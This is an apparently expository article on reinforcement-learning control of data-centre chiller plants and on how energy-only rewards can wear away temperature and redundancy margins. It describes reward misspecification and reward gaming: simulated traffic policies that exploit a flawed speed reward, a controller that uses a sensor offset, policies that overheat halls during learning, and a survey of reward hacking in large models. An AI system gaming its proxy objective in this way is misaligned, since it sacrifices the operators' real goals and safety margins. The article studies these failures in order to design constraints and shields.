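# Reinforcement learning for energy efficiency and the loss of safety margins: constrained training and runtime shields

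## The controller, the plant and the margins at stake

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from a score. It sends a command, receives a score for the result, and over many rounds shifts towards commands that score higher. Data centre cooling has become one of its industrial uses. Servers turn the electricity they draw into heat, which other machines have to carry away. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) puts cooling at about 30 to 40% of a typical data centre's energy use. The potential savings are therefore large if the program is scored on negative energy use, so that using less energy earns a higher score.

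Some of the energy savings can come from reducing safety margins that the operator would rather keep. A safety margin is the distance between the operating point and a physical limit, or the spare capacity that covers a failure. Cooling plants have both kinds, because they run colder than they must and have more machines than they need. These margins can use extra electricity on ordinary days and help only when something goes wrong, so a controller that learns from ordinary days and is scored only on energy will tend to give them up.

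The size of the savings is less certain than the publicity suggests. The best-known figure, a 40% cut in Google's cooling energy reported in 2016, came from neural-network recommendations. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts that critics faulted it for a lack of peer review and reproducibility, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source. Field trials give firmer numbers. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) alternated daily between a learned controller and a rule-based one for three months at each of two sites, and measured savings of about 9% and 13%. Zhan and colleagues report savings of 14 to 21% from 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre.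 The failures that spare capacity exists for seldom occur within a few months of operation, so neither result establishes how the learned controllers affected the safety margins.

### One control step

Luo and colleagues built a system that controls a chiller plant. In the plant, large refrigeration machines called chillers cool water, pumps send it round the building, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors.

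Every five minutes the controller reads an observation of 50 values, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on. It then sends a command of 12 numbers. Most are setpoints, which are targets for the local controllers already inside the equipment, such as 44 °F (about 7 °C) for the water leaving chiller 2. The plant runs under that command for five minutes. The reward is the negative of the energy the plant used in that time, so using 50 kWh would give a reward of −50. The next step starts from the new sensor values, which depend partly on the command and partly on the weather and the load.

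The mathematical form of this loop is a Markov decision process, written (S, A, P, r, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of commands. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the plant moves to state s′ when the controller sends command a in state s. The reward is r(s, a), and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts against an immediate one. A policy π is the learned rule that maps what the controller observes to the command it sends. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

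E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

"Markov" means that the present state and command alone determine the probabilities of the next state. A real plant only approximates this. For example, dirt inside a heat exchanger affects the next temperature but may not show up on any sensor. Luo and colleagues concede that what they call the state is only the observation.

The policy improves by way of a second quantity, Q^π(s, a), the return to expect from sending command a now and following π afterwards. Given an estimate of it from past data, a better policy sends the highest-valued command in each state:

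π′(s) = argmaxₐ Q^π(s, a)

The program then gathers data under π′, estimates again, and repeats. Luo and colleagues ran this cycle daily on the real buildings. Ten neural networks learned to predict the energy use and the extreme sensor readings over the next 15 minutes for any candidate command. At each step the controller generated up to 100,000 candidates and discarded those with a predicted violation. It usually sent the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalizing candidates on which the networks disagreed. About one step in twenty, it tried a command whose outcome was less certain, because a day yields only some 300 data points and a policy that never varies its commands produces no data on the alternatives.

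When no candidate survived, control went back to the building's old rule-based program. This was the fallback controller, a simple, trusted controller that takes over when the learned one fails or the plant rejects it.

### Why plants keep room to spare

A common upper limit for the air entering servers is 32 °C, the allowable maximum for one class of equipment under the guidelines of ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers. Zhan and colleagues write that most data centres still use hand-tuned controllers that stay conservatively below their limits.

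Servers keep producing heat when the cooling stops. In an experiment published in 2018, Tradat, Puvvadi and colleagues switched off a blower in a test room with 242 busy servers and waited until the air at the inlets came close to 32 °C. Starting from supply air at 15 °C, this took about 46 minutes with the aisle closed off, and about 25 minutes when they opened its doors five minutes into the failure. Denser rooms allow far less time. *The heat is on but the CRACs are off now what*, in Engineered Systems, uses a model in which inlet air in a room with three times the power density of a lightly loaded one passes 100 °F (38 °C) after thirty seconds without airflow.

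Replacement cooling arrives slowly. In the same model, the standby chiller reaches full capacity four and a half minutes after mains power is lost, and all the chillers do so after seven and a half. Properly cold water reaches the room a minute later. Heat can lengthen the delay. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* describes sites in Sydney where the returning water gets so warm that the chillers are difficult to restart. When an Amazon data centre in northern Virginia overheated in May 2026, the company said it was taking longer than expected to bring extra cooling online, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud outage at North Virginia data center largely resolved*.

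Operators also don't know exactly how warm the air is. Tradat and colleagues found that the servers' built-in inlet sensors underestimated the time to overheating by 32% compared with separate sensors in the aisle. In an earlier experiment they cite, estimates based on the air outside the servers erred in the dangerous direction, overstating that time by 70%. The load can also jump as computing jobs start or a building fills with people.

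Distance to the limit gives time to respond to all of these, while redundancy supplies spare cooling. Traver (2020), in *Mission Related*, a set of slides from the data-centre certifier Uptime Institute, uses N for the number of units a site needs to meet its load. N+1 means one more than that, so the site can still meet its load if any single unit fails. Uptime Institute (2021) describes redundant chillers and pumps as an increased margin of safety against equipment failures. Taking a unit out of service for maintenance uses up that spare, leaving an N+1 plant with only N units until the work is finished.

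A single spare also covers only one failure. In November 2025 staff at a CyrusOne data centre near Chicago drained the cooling towers incorrectly before a frost, and the cooling system overloaded. The exchange operator CME said the first attempts at repair made matters worse and several chillers failed, according to Energy Connects' *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). CME's markets stopped for more than ten hours. Insurance Journal's *CME Data Center Bolsters Backup Cooling After 10-Hour Outage* (2025) reports that CyrusOne later installed more redundancy. CyrusOne blamed human error, so the case is not evidence against learned control, but it does show why safety margins are needed. Cooling accounted for 14% of impactful outages in Uptime Institute's 2026 analysis, second only to power, according to Data Centre & Network News' *Extreme weather prompts revision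 of cooling strategies*.

### An example plant

An invented plant makes it possible to put numbers on all this. Every value here is illustrative and describes no real site.

| Quantity | Value (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Heat from the servers | 1,000 kW |
| Capacity of one cooling unit | 250 kW |
| Units needed (N) | 4 |
| Units installed (N+1) | 5 |
| Heat capacity of the room | 10 MJ/K |
| Limit on air temperature | 32 °C |
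| Time a stopped unit takes to start | 120 s |

The heat capacity is the energy that warms the whole room, air and equipment together, by one degree. Temperature then follows from an energy balance:

heat capacity × rate of warming = heat produced − heat removed

Suppose four units are running, the fifth is idle, and one of the four fails. The plant is then 250 kW short, and because the room's heat capacity is 10,000 kJ per degree, it warms by 0.025 °C per second. If the idle unit starts at once but delivers no cooling for 120 seconds, the room warms by 3 °C. It must therefore be at 29 °C or below when the unit fails to avoid exceeding 32 °C. If all five units are running at 200 kW each when one fails, the other four can carry the full load, and the room does not warm if they ramp up without delay.

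So the two kinds of margin can partly compensate for each other. Idling the spare is safe only with a temperature margin of 3 °C. A controller may reduce that margin one day and idle the spare another day without causing harm, but then cause harm by doing both on the same afternoon.

The 120 seconds is an optimistic assumption. Over the four and a half minutes in the Engineered Systems model, which include the switch to generators, the temperature would rise by 6.75 °C. Using a single temperature is also a simplification, because an average can hide a hot spot. *Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure* uses the same kind of balance, with one thermal mass for the whole system, to estimate an average temperature rise after a measured pump failure. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) criticises most studies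 of learned cooling for either working at the level of the building or treating a data centre as one thermal zone, and the same criticism applies to the example plant.

### Hard limits, average limits and preferences

"Keep the air below 32 °C" can mean at least three things to a controller, and they protect the servers to very different degrees.

A hard limit must hold at every step. For the example plant this includes the two minutes after a failure.

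An average limit restricts a total or a share over some period. For example, a rule might let the air exceed 32 °C in at most 1% of a day's 288 five-minute steps, which allows two full steps, or ten minutes. When the example plant is one unit short, it warms by 15 °C in ten minutes, and the rule still counts the day as a success. Scores of this type are common. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, reports the percentage of time that temperatures stay in their ideal range. The rule-based baseline stayed in range 76.9% of the time. One learned controller used about 13% less cooling power at the server level but stayed in range only 64.9% of the time. A variant that also controlled valves saved about 10% and stayed in range 77.1% of the time. The first controller achieved part of its saving by letting temperatures leave the range more often, and the percentage doesn't show whether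 they left it by half a degree or five.

A preference enters the reward as a penalty for warm air. For each sensor in the cold aisle, Zhan and colleagues subtract a weight times ln(1 + exp(T − ρ)), where T is the temperature and ρ the threshold. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.13 two degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at it and 2.13 two degrees above. Because the penalty rises smoothly through ρ, the policy earns more reward by letting the air get too warm if the savings from slower fans outweigh the extra penalty. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) likewise combines electricity demand and a comfort penalty into one number. A heavy enough weight may work well in practice, and Zhan and colleagues report no violation in their 2,000 hours. That is a good record, but it covers only the conditions of those hours, and a hard limit has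 to hold outside them too. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) reviews a method that first imitates an existing controller and then corrects unsafe commands, which led to far fewer thermal violations than adjusting the reward alone.

Luo and colleagues could not make every limit on their controller hard. They could guarantee its 59 constraints on commands, because a program can check a command before sending it. Another 24 constraints concerned future sensor readings, as do the limits that matter most to servers. The team found these impossible to guarantee, so it accepted small violations and used predictions to filter commands, which protects the plant as long as the predictions are right.

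### When conditions change

Predictions are most likely to go wrong under distribution shift, when operating conditions differ from those used in training or modelling. In a hotter summer, for example, a policy trained on data from outdoor temperatures up to 33 °C has to extrapolate at 38 °C. India and Europe had record heat in 2026, with temperatures above 40 °C, according to Outlook Business' *Heatwaves Add New Risks to India's AI Data Centre Expansion; Here's How* (2026). ServerNews' *Британская больница Queen Alexandra объявила о критическом инциденте* reports that the chillers of a hospital's data centre in Portsmouth, England, failed during a heatwave.

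Heat exchanger fouling is slower and harder to detect. Scale, biofilm and dust reduce a chiller's capacity over months or years, and cleaning restores it overnight, so the plant changes both as fouling builds up and when it is removed. If fouling takes 5% from every unit of the example plant, four units remove only 950 kW, so the site needs all five and has lost its redundancy without triggering an alarm. If one unit then fails, the remaining four fall 50 kW short of the heat load, and the room warms by 18 °C an hour.

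Sensors drift as well. In one building studied by Luo and colleagues, the supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F, and a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the master sensor used to check that limit. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the master reading to exactly 45 °F. The team lists this as an improvement, which it is if the master sensor is accurate. If the master sensor had drifted instead, the same command would have sent out water 2 °F too warm while the records showed full compliance.

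The policy can also cause a shift itself. Zhan and colleagues point out that historical data from data centres cover a narrow range because conventional controllers produced them. A policy that saves energy by running the plant closer to its limits takes it to where the data are scarcest.

Engineers building such a controller must therefore first work out which margins its reward will use up on the particular plant. They then write the physical limits and the redundancy as constraints, so that training can maximise the reward while keeping violations within a budget. Because a budget can still allow violations, they add a shield, which checks each command at run time and blocks or changes unsafe ones. They can derive the shield from a finite model of the plant or have it correct continuous commands directly. They then test the controller under changed conditions, maintain the shield as the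 plant ages, and finally evaluate the controller in a working plant.

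## Working out which margins an energy reward will use up

An energy reward uses up a margin when a smaller margin takes less electricity and nothing else in the reward offsets the loss. Let m be the size of the margin and E(m) the energy the plant uses when it keeps that much. Training then searches for the cheapest m above whatever lower bound m_min the equipment or the engineers impose:

minimise E(m), subject to m ≥ m_min

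If E rises with m all the way, any margin above m_min can shrink a little and save energy, so the optimum is m_min itself. The limit binds, which means that the best policy sits exactly on it. If E has its lowest point at some larger margin, the policy settles there and the limit makes no difference. So engineers first need the slope of E, which is the price of the margin in energy. (The same price reappears as a Lagrange multiplier in training under constraints.)

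Suppose that in the example plant each degree of cooling takes 4 kW of electricity (an illustrative figure, like all the others). An operator who holds the air at 24 °C, 8 °C below the limit, uses an extra 32 kW to keep that margin. A policy with 32 °C as its only limit earns the most reward at 32 °C, with no margin left. If the engineers forget to include that limit, the policy lets the air warm to the highest setpoint the equipment accepts. This happens even when training works correctly, and better training brings the plant closer to the bound.

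### A theorem about what the reward leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general version of this argument. They describe the world by L attributes, and more of any one raises a person's utility U. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C rises with every attribute, so at the edge of the feasible region, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute k also has a lowest value, b_k. A machine then raises a proxy reward, which depends on only J of the L attributes, until it reaches its maximum.

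Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest value. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the shared resource. The machine could then put that resource into an attribute the proxy includes, and the proxy would rise, so the process would not have settled.

That need not be harmful, and the paper's second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For any level of utility u, however low, the machine will push utility down to u or below, provided that a missing attribute can fall far enough and that the feasible states with utility of at least u always form a compact set. Loosely, compactness here means that a big enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are one way to meet this condition, because the more of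 an attribute a person already has, the less another unit is worth compared with the resource it takes up.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes whose squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives each attribute a value of 5 and a total utility of 20. Optimising a proxy that covers only two attributes pushes the other two down, and if those can't go below zero, total utility ends at about 14. In their plot, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly as optimisation continued. A cooling plant could follow the same path. The first degree or two of warming may remove only unneeded margin, so a short trial would record a real saving and no harm.

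For the plant, the attributes are the energy saved, the distance to the temperature limit and the spare capacity ready to run, and an energy reward covers only the first. But the theorem depends on assumptions that a plant may not meet. It requires the machine to optimise completely, whereas engineers stop training after some number of days. More importantly, it requires C to rise with every attribute, which for a plant means that widening any margin uses more energy. Some margins can be widened without using more energy, as with the fans described below, and the theorem doesn't apply to them.

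One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to hold every attribute missing from the proxy at its starting value, so that any rise in the proxy is a real gain. An operator could fix the air temperature and the number of running units, and let the policy save energy in other ways. They concede that this is difficult in general, because the list of things to protect may be long and partly unknown. The list for a cooling plant is shorter, but it is still easy to miss something. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2020) cites data from Microsoft sites cooled by outside air, where disk failures correlated ten times more strongly with humidity than with temperature. A policy with only a temperature limit could use up the humidity margin.

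The other remedy is for a person to revise the proxy periodically so that it always includes the attributes that currently matter most per unit of the shared resource. A margin matters more as it shrinks, so at some point the person has to add it to the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee that this method brings improvement holds only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react. Operators would also need to know how much margin remained at each revision, which an energy meter doesn't measure.

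### Experiments with flawed rewards

The theorem doesn't show how often ordinary training ends badly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards for four simulated settings: road traffic, epidemic policy, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They trained policies on each flawed reward and scored them on the true one. As they made the neural networks larger, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases.

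In four of those five, the fall was sudden. One traffic reward was based on high average speed instead of short commutes. Small networks learned to merge a car onto the motorway by slowing the others slightly. Larger networks kept the car stopped on the slip road so that the many cars already on the motorway could keep their speed. This raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. A larger network for a plant therefore needs new tests even if the reward hasn't changed.

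The kind of flaw also mattered. Four of the nine rewards had the right terms in the wrong proportions, and only one of these did harm as the networks grew, although another did so with longer training. Of the five that measured the wrong thing, or only part of the system, four did harm. An energy reward with no term for spare capacity looks most like their epidemic reward that ignored political cost, which was among the harmful ones. Their traffic reward that measured speed only near the merge is similar to monitoring a data hall with sensors in only some of its aisles. Nine cases that the researchers chose themselves can't give a failure rate, but they suggest that a missing term is more dangerous than a slightly wrong weight.

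Much of the later work concerns language models. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar pattern in which a higher proxy score goes with better output early in training, but stops doing so once training reaches outputs where the proxy is no longer reliable. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) has a more direct warning for plant engineers. In its main example, the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate step, and the best policy under that proxy stays at that step and never reaches the goal. A policy rewarded for each running spare could fail in this way if it collected the bonus with all five units throttled back and the air too warm.

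### The direction depends on the equipment

Whether an energy reward removes a spare or keeps it running depends on how the machine's power changes with its load. Engineers often model fan power as the cube of fan speed, as Le and colleagues note. Let one fan at full speed draw 1 unit of power, so that four draw 4. Five fans at 80% speed move the same amount of air, since 5 × 0.8 = 4, and they draw

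5 × 0.8³ = 2.56

Running the spare fan alongside the other four saves 36% of the energy. If one fails, the remaining four only need to speed up. In this case, an energy reward protects redundancy even though nobody designed it to. Google has reported savings from spreading load over more equipment.

Chillers can behave in the opposite way, because a running chiller may draw some power regardless of its load. Suppose each unit in the example plant draws a fixed 15 kW plus 0.2 kW for every kilowatt of heat it removes (illustrative). Then

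four units at 250 kW: 4 × (15 + 50) = 260 kW

five units at 200 kW: 5 × (15 + 40) = 275 kW

The part that depends on heat is 200 kW in both cases, so stopping the fifth unit saves its fixed 15 kW, or about 5%. But if the chillers needed less than 0.185 kW per kilowatt of heat at 80% load, an improvement of more than 7.5%, running all five would use less power.

Raising the temperature of a data hall may not save energy overall, because servers have their own fans, which speed up in warm air. In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues simulated a data hall under a conventional controller and raised its temperature setpoint from 20 to 24 °C. Cooling power fell, but server power rose. A reward that counts only cooling energy would therefore push the temperature up, while one that counts the whole building's energy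 might not. Their learned policy, which they scored on total power, supplied colder air at a lower flow rate and cut server power by more than 20%. The size of this reduction depends on how the simulator models server fans, but the direction of the effect is plausible and easy to overlook.

To find the direction on a real plant, engineers can change one margin at a time while the heat load stays constant, in a calibrated model or on the equipment itself, and record whatever energy the reward counts. They also have to look at the margins together. Starting from 24 °C with all five chillers running, which takes 275 kW, the example plant has these options:

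| Air temperature | Units running | Power saved | Temperature after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 °C | 5 | 0 | 24 °C |
| 32 °C | 5 | 32 kW (12%) | 32 °C |
| 29 °C | 4 | 35 kW (13%) | 32 °C |
| 32 °C | 4 | 47 kW (17%) | 35 °C |

The policy in the last row has the highest reward and is the only one that breaks the limit after a single failure. It keeps to 32 °C on every day without a failure. All three savings lie within the 9 to 21% reported in the field trials of learned controllers, so an energy figure alone can't show which margins a policy has given up.

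The same check works for other machines. A lorry that follows another closely meets less air resistance but has less room to brake. Lowering a processor's voltage cuts its power but slows its circuits, leaving signals less time to spare before the next clock tick. Switching off a mobile base station saves its fixed power but removes coverage that overlapped with its neighbours'. In each case, the change that saves energy also reduces the margin, so a reward for saving energy alone would favour it.

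### Why training hides the value of a spare

A policy could in principle learn the value of a spare from experience, by losing reward whenever a failure overheated the room. The trouble is that failures are rare. Suppose each running unit fails once a year on average. Four running units then have four failures a year, and the chance of at least one in a one-day training episode is

1 − e^(−4/365) ≈ 1.1%

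A training run of 50 days has a 58% chance of containing no failure at all.

A failure overheats the example plant only if the spare is idle and the air is above 29 °C. If both conditions hold a tenth of the time, a harmful failure happens about once every two and a half years. Stopping the spare saves 15 kW around the clock, or 360 kWh a day, so it looks like the better choice on nearly every day of data.

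Old logs are no better, and may be worse. If the operators always kept a spare running, their records show the air staying cool after failures. A model fitted to those records will predict that failures are harmless, which is correct with five units running. But the records contain no failure with four running and the fifth idle, so the model may make the same prediction there, with no data to correct it.

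Wang and colleagues measured this kind of error for temperature. They trained a neural network on records from a safe conventional controller, and it predicted overheating badly when they tested it. When they trained the same network on data from random commands, its predictions were within 0.5 °C on average, but those commands had overheated the simulated hall. An equation for the hall's heat balance, fitted only to the safe records, had an average error below 0.9 °C because its form came from physics.

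So knowledge of what a failure does has to come from a source other than ordinary operation, such as a heat balance or a simulator. In a simulator, engineers can trigger failures as often as they like, which removes the problem of rarity as long as the simulated room warms at the right speed. Simulating failures more often than they really happen will make the policy value the spare too highly, but this is safer than valuing it too little.

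### Overheating in a simulated data hall

The main experiment by Wang and colleagues tested a reward that contained temperature terms but no strict limit. They used the building simulator EnergyPlus to model a hall in Singapore, where a policy chose the temperature and flow rate of the supply air every 15 minutes. They trained the policy for 50 days, then froze it and tested it for a year. The air in the hall was supposed to stay at or below 32 °C.

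With a target temperature of 21 °C, the reward at each step was

r = exp(−0.5 (T − 21)²) − 0.00001 P − 0.1 ([T − 22.5]₊ + [19.5 − T]₊)

where T is the air temperature, P is the total power and [x]₊ means x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The first term rewards staying near the target and the last one is a penalty for leaving the band around it. The limit of 32 °C appears nowhere. A step at 33 °C scores only 0.1 less than a step at 32 °C, and if P is in watts, as the size of its weight suggests, a policy could make up the difference by saving 10 kW.

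With the first term removed and the penalty kept, the temperature varied widely and the hall used less power. This is the closest the experiment comes to testing a margin that the reward doesn't account for. With the term restored, the finished policies stayed near their targets for the whole test year and used 20 to 25% less power than the conventional controller. Based on those results, the penalty seems to have worked.

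During the 4,800 steps of learning, however, the average number of violations passed 1,000 at some target temperatures. In some violations the air was more than 15 °C above the limit, even with the target at 21 °C. With a penalty, a policy learns to avoid overheating only after it has overheated the hall, and no operator would accept 47 °C during training.

Wang and colleagues then added two protections. They first trained the policy to imitate the conventional controller. Then a heat-balance model predicted the result of each command, and a program replaced any command predicted to push the temperature above 32 °C with the nearest one predicted to be safe. Under a simple daily load, the version with both protections had five violations in 50 days, compared with about 500 for a policy that also began by imitation but then relied on the penalty. The protected version saved 26.4% of total power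 in Singapore's climate and 22.7% in Chicago's.

A harder test used the recorded load of 4,000 real servers, which changed within each 15-minute step:

| Controller | Total power | Violations | Middle half of violations, above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 110.69 kW | not given | not given |
| Penalty in the reward | 79.48 kW | 3,446 | 1.86 to 7.13 °C |
| Corrected, assuming a constant load during each step | 81.27 kW | 42 | 0.42 to 1.31 °C |
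| Corrected, assuming the fastest load rise on record | 82.22 kW | 18 | 0.14 to 0.73 °C |

Preventing the overheating reduced the energy saving by 2.7 kW out of 31.2 kW. Violations fell by 99.5%, though the eighteen that remained are still too many for a hard limit. If the penalty-trained policy had saved most of its energy by overheating the hall, most of the saving would have disappeared. The violations seem to have come mainly from trial and error, and the energy saving from better settings. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a penalty doesn't protect a plant during learning, and weaker evidence that an energy reward makes a finished policy exceed its limits.

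Learning can also take much longer than 50 days. In the extended version of the study, *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wang, Cao and colleagues report that policies without the imitation stage took around 400 days to reach a similar reward.

None of this tests redundancy, because the policy could change only the air's temperature and flow and could not stop a cooling unit. Wang and colleagues suggest starting the standby unit whenever the air temperature gets close to the limit, to prevent the last few violations. That would protect the temperature limit by using up redundancy. If another unit failed while the standby unit was already running, there would be no spare left to start.

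Their experiments were all simulations, as were those of Pan and colleagues. The nearest case from a working plant is Luo and colleagues' controller, which ran the supply water exactly at its limit, as the constrained-optimum argument predicts. No policy in any of these studies removed redundancy, and in Luo and colleagues' system a rule set the number of running chillers. The claim that an energy reward will idle a spare chiller is therefore based on the energy used to run one, not on an observed case.

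### Whether a larger penalty is enough

A larger penalty can stop a policy from crossing a limit that it reaches every day. In the example plant, one degree of warming saves 4 kW. If the penalty for each degree above 32 °C is greater than the reward for saving 4 kW, crossing the limit lowers the total reward, and a policy that finds the true optimum will stop at 32 °C. Increasing the penalty further doesn't move that optimum, so the air stays at 32 °C, with no margin below the limit.

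The spare chiller needs a much larger penalty. Suppose the air is at 32 °C with the spare idle, so that any failure overheats the room. Stopping the spare saves 360 kWh a day, and a failure occurs on 1.1% of days. Keeping it running is worthwhile only if each overheating costs more than

360 / 0.011 ≈ 33,000 kWh

of reward. Engineers are free to choose such a number. But in the 58% of 50-day training runs that contain no failure, the penalty never applies, and its size is irrelevant. The same is true of logs from a plant that always kept its spare running.

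Very large weights also interfere with learning the rest of the task. Le and colleagues found that with fixed penalty weights a policy may minimise only energy or only violations, and that good weights are hard to choose because they depend on the limits. Using a simulation with weather and equipment data from a real test site in the tropics, they compared fixed weights with weights that rose during training whenever average temperature or humidity was too high. With limits of 32 °C and 65% humidity, the fixed-weight policy used less cooling power during training but exceeded the humidity limit by more, so part of its energy advantage came from the violations. With looser limits, the policy with adjustable weights generally did better on energy too. At the strictest setting, neither policy kept even the average temperature below 32 °C.

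A penalty also shapes a policy only under the conditions that occur in training. In *Reinforcement Learning Testbed for Power-Consumption Optimization*, Moriyama, De Magistris and colleagues (2018) trained policies for a simulated two-room data centre with the same reward and penalty weights but different weather, then tested them in five American climates. The policy trained only on San Francisco's mild weather used 18.9% less power than the built-in controller and kept 88.2% of temperatures between 22 and 25 °C. The one also trained on weather from Colorado and Florida used 22.1% less and kept 99.6% in that range. The range is much narrower than a safety limit, so the misses weren't dangerous in themselves, but the wider training improved both temperature control and energy use.

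Because failures are rare, engineers can penalize the loss of margin instead of the overheating itself. At every step, a program can calculate how warm the room would get if one of the running units failed then. In the example plant with the spare idle, this is the present temperature plus 3 °C. A policy that keeps the room at 31 °C would lose reward for the predicted 34 °C, so it could learn the value of the spare without waiting for a failure.

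## Writing physical limits and redundancy as constraints

Engineers can set a hard limit on the temperature a room would reach after a failure, as well as a penalty, so that no energy saving justifies letting it exceed 32 °C. They write such limits by turning what they know about the plant into inequalities that a program can evaluate at every step. The program can check some of these inequalities before it sends a command, but others depend on what the plant does next.

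### Limits on commands and on future readings

Luo and colleagues gave their controller both kinds. The 59 constraints on commands were bounds such as

x ≤ a ≤ y

where a is the command. At one site, for example, the setpoint for each chiller's water had to lie between 40 and 52 °F (4 and 11 °C), and the controller could run one, two or three cooling towers.

The other 24 constraints concerned future sensor readings. A simple one might keep the supply water at or below 45 °F:

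max(θ₁, …, θ_T) ≤ 45

where θₜ is the reading at step t and T is the last step covered. Some were much harder to write. In one, the upper limit on a temperature was itself a formula, made up of other measurements and of values that the facility managers could change.

The same division exists in electricity grids. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes bounds on commands as straightforward to enforce, and identifies the main difficulty as finding commands that keep the grid's next state within limits, because the grid responds nonlinearly.

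Bounding a controller's commands doesn't guarantee that the plant stays within its limits, because a setpoint is only a target. In the example plant, if a unit failed, the room could warm past 32 °C even while the controller kept the air setpoint at 24 °C and satisfied every bound on its commands.

### Filtering commands by prediction

Luo and colleagues' controller filtered its candidate commands using the predictions of its ten neural networks. For an upper limit u, it kept a command only if

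μ + ασ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions for the highest reading in the next 15 minutes, σ is their standard deviation and α is a weight, which the team set to 1. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.4 °F. If σ is 0.3 °F, the sum is 44.7 °F and the command passes. If σ is 0.8 °F, the sum is 45.2 °F and the controller discards it. The controller therefore keeps further from the limit when the networks disagree.

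Disagreement is only a rough guide to error, though. The ten networks had the same structure and learned from the same data, so a gap in the data could cause the same error in all of them. Early on, the team also found that networks trained on records from the building's old rule-based program often predicted from the state alone, because the program had sent much the same commands all the time. Such a network predicts the same result for every candidate command, so a filter built on it passes all of them or none.

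The average prediction error didn't reveal this, because the commands in the records hardly varied. The team therefore changed one command at a time, held the other inputs fixed, and compared the change in the prediction with a few dozen relationships known from engineering and past data. They came to rely mainly on this test when deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the test results, they gave the networks fewer inputs, even where this increased the average error. They also trained the networks only on data from the learned controller, although the old program had produced about ten times as much.

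The two sites that saved about 9% and 13% were a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, probably because heavily loaded equipment leaves the controller fewer choices. The learned controller met its constraints on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the rule-based program did. Since the two ran on alternate days, this is fair evidence that the savings didn't come from breaking limits more often. However, the filter could not check redundancy, because the networks predicted what the sensors would read next, not what they would read if a chiller failed.

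### Why rules set the number of chillers

The command that matters most to redundancy is the number of running chillers. Luo and colleagues wrote rules to choose it, based on engineering knowledge and past data, and left the other commands to the networks. A constraint prevented the chillers from turning on and off more than once every two hours, so before stopping one, a controller would have to know that the others could provide enough cooling for the next two hours, which is eight times as far ahead as the networks predicted.

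Their records also show that an energy reward could have led a policy controlling the chillers to stop a spare at low load and keep it running at high load. In one range of mild weather, two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of around 200 tons (700 kW), but less at 800 tons (2,800 kW).

Power stations have similar restrictions. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems for safe reinforcement learning, includes unit commitment, the problem of deciding which generators to run and when. Its constraints include a minimum time for which each generator must stay on or off and a requirement for reserve capacity. For a policy to respect limits like these, its observation has to include how long each unit has been on or off. Otherwise it can't distinguish a spare that could start now from one that has to wait.

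### The loss of any one unit

A redundancy constraint specifies what must hold if a failure occurs. In the example plant, if any one unit fails, the air must stay at or below 32 °C until the spare starts, and the units running after that must be able to carry the whole load.

Let Q be the heat load in kilowatts, n the number of running units and T the air temperature. If one unit fails, the remaining n − 1 can remove 250(n − 1) kW, so the shortfall is

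D = max(0, Q − 250(n − 1))

The room's heat capacity is 10,000 kJ/K and the spare takes 120 seconds to start. The limit on temperature is therefore

T + 120 × D / 10,000 ≤ 32

With four units running and a load of 1,000 kW, D is 250 kW, which gives the same 29 °C ceiling as before. With five units running, D is zero and the ceiling is 32 °C.

Sensors report T and n at every step, so the controller can check this inequality without predicting when a failure will occur. It may stop the fifth unit only if the air is at 29 °C or below, and it must then keep the air at or below that temperature.

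The other part of the constraint concerns m, the number of units in working order:

250(m − 1) ≥ Q

With all five units working, this gives 1,000 ≥ 1,000, so the constraint only just holds. If one unit is out for maintenance, the left side falls to 750, and no air temperature can make up the difference. The specification then needs a separate instruction, such as moving computing jobs to another site until the unit is back in service.

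The 29 °C ceiling is sensitive to details that a first draft can easily miss:

| Illustrative case | Warming after one failure | Highest safe air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Four units, spare starts in 120 s | 3 K | 29 °C |
| Four units, heat load of 900 kW | 1.8 K | 30.2 °C |
| Four units, spare starts in 150 s | 3.75 K | 28.25 °C |
| Four units, start command up to 300 s late | 10.5 K | 21.5 °C |
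| Five units, the others respond at once | 0 K | 32 °C |
| Five units, the others take 60 s to reach full output | 0.6 K | 31.4 °C |

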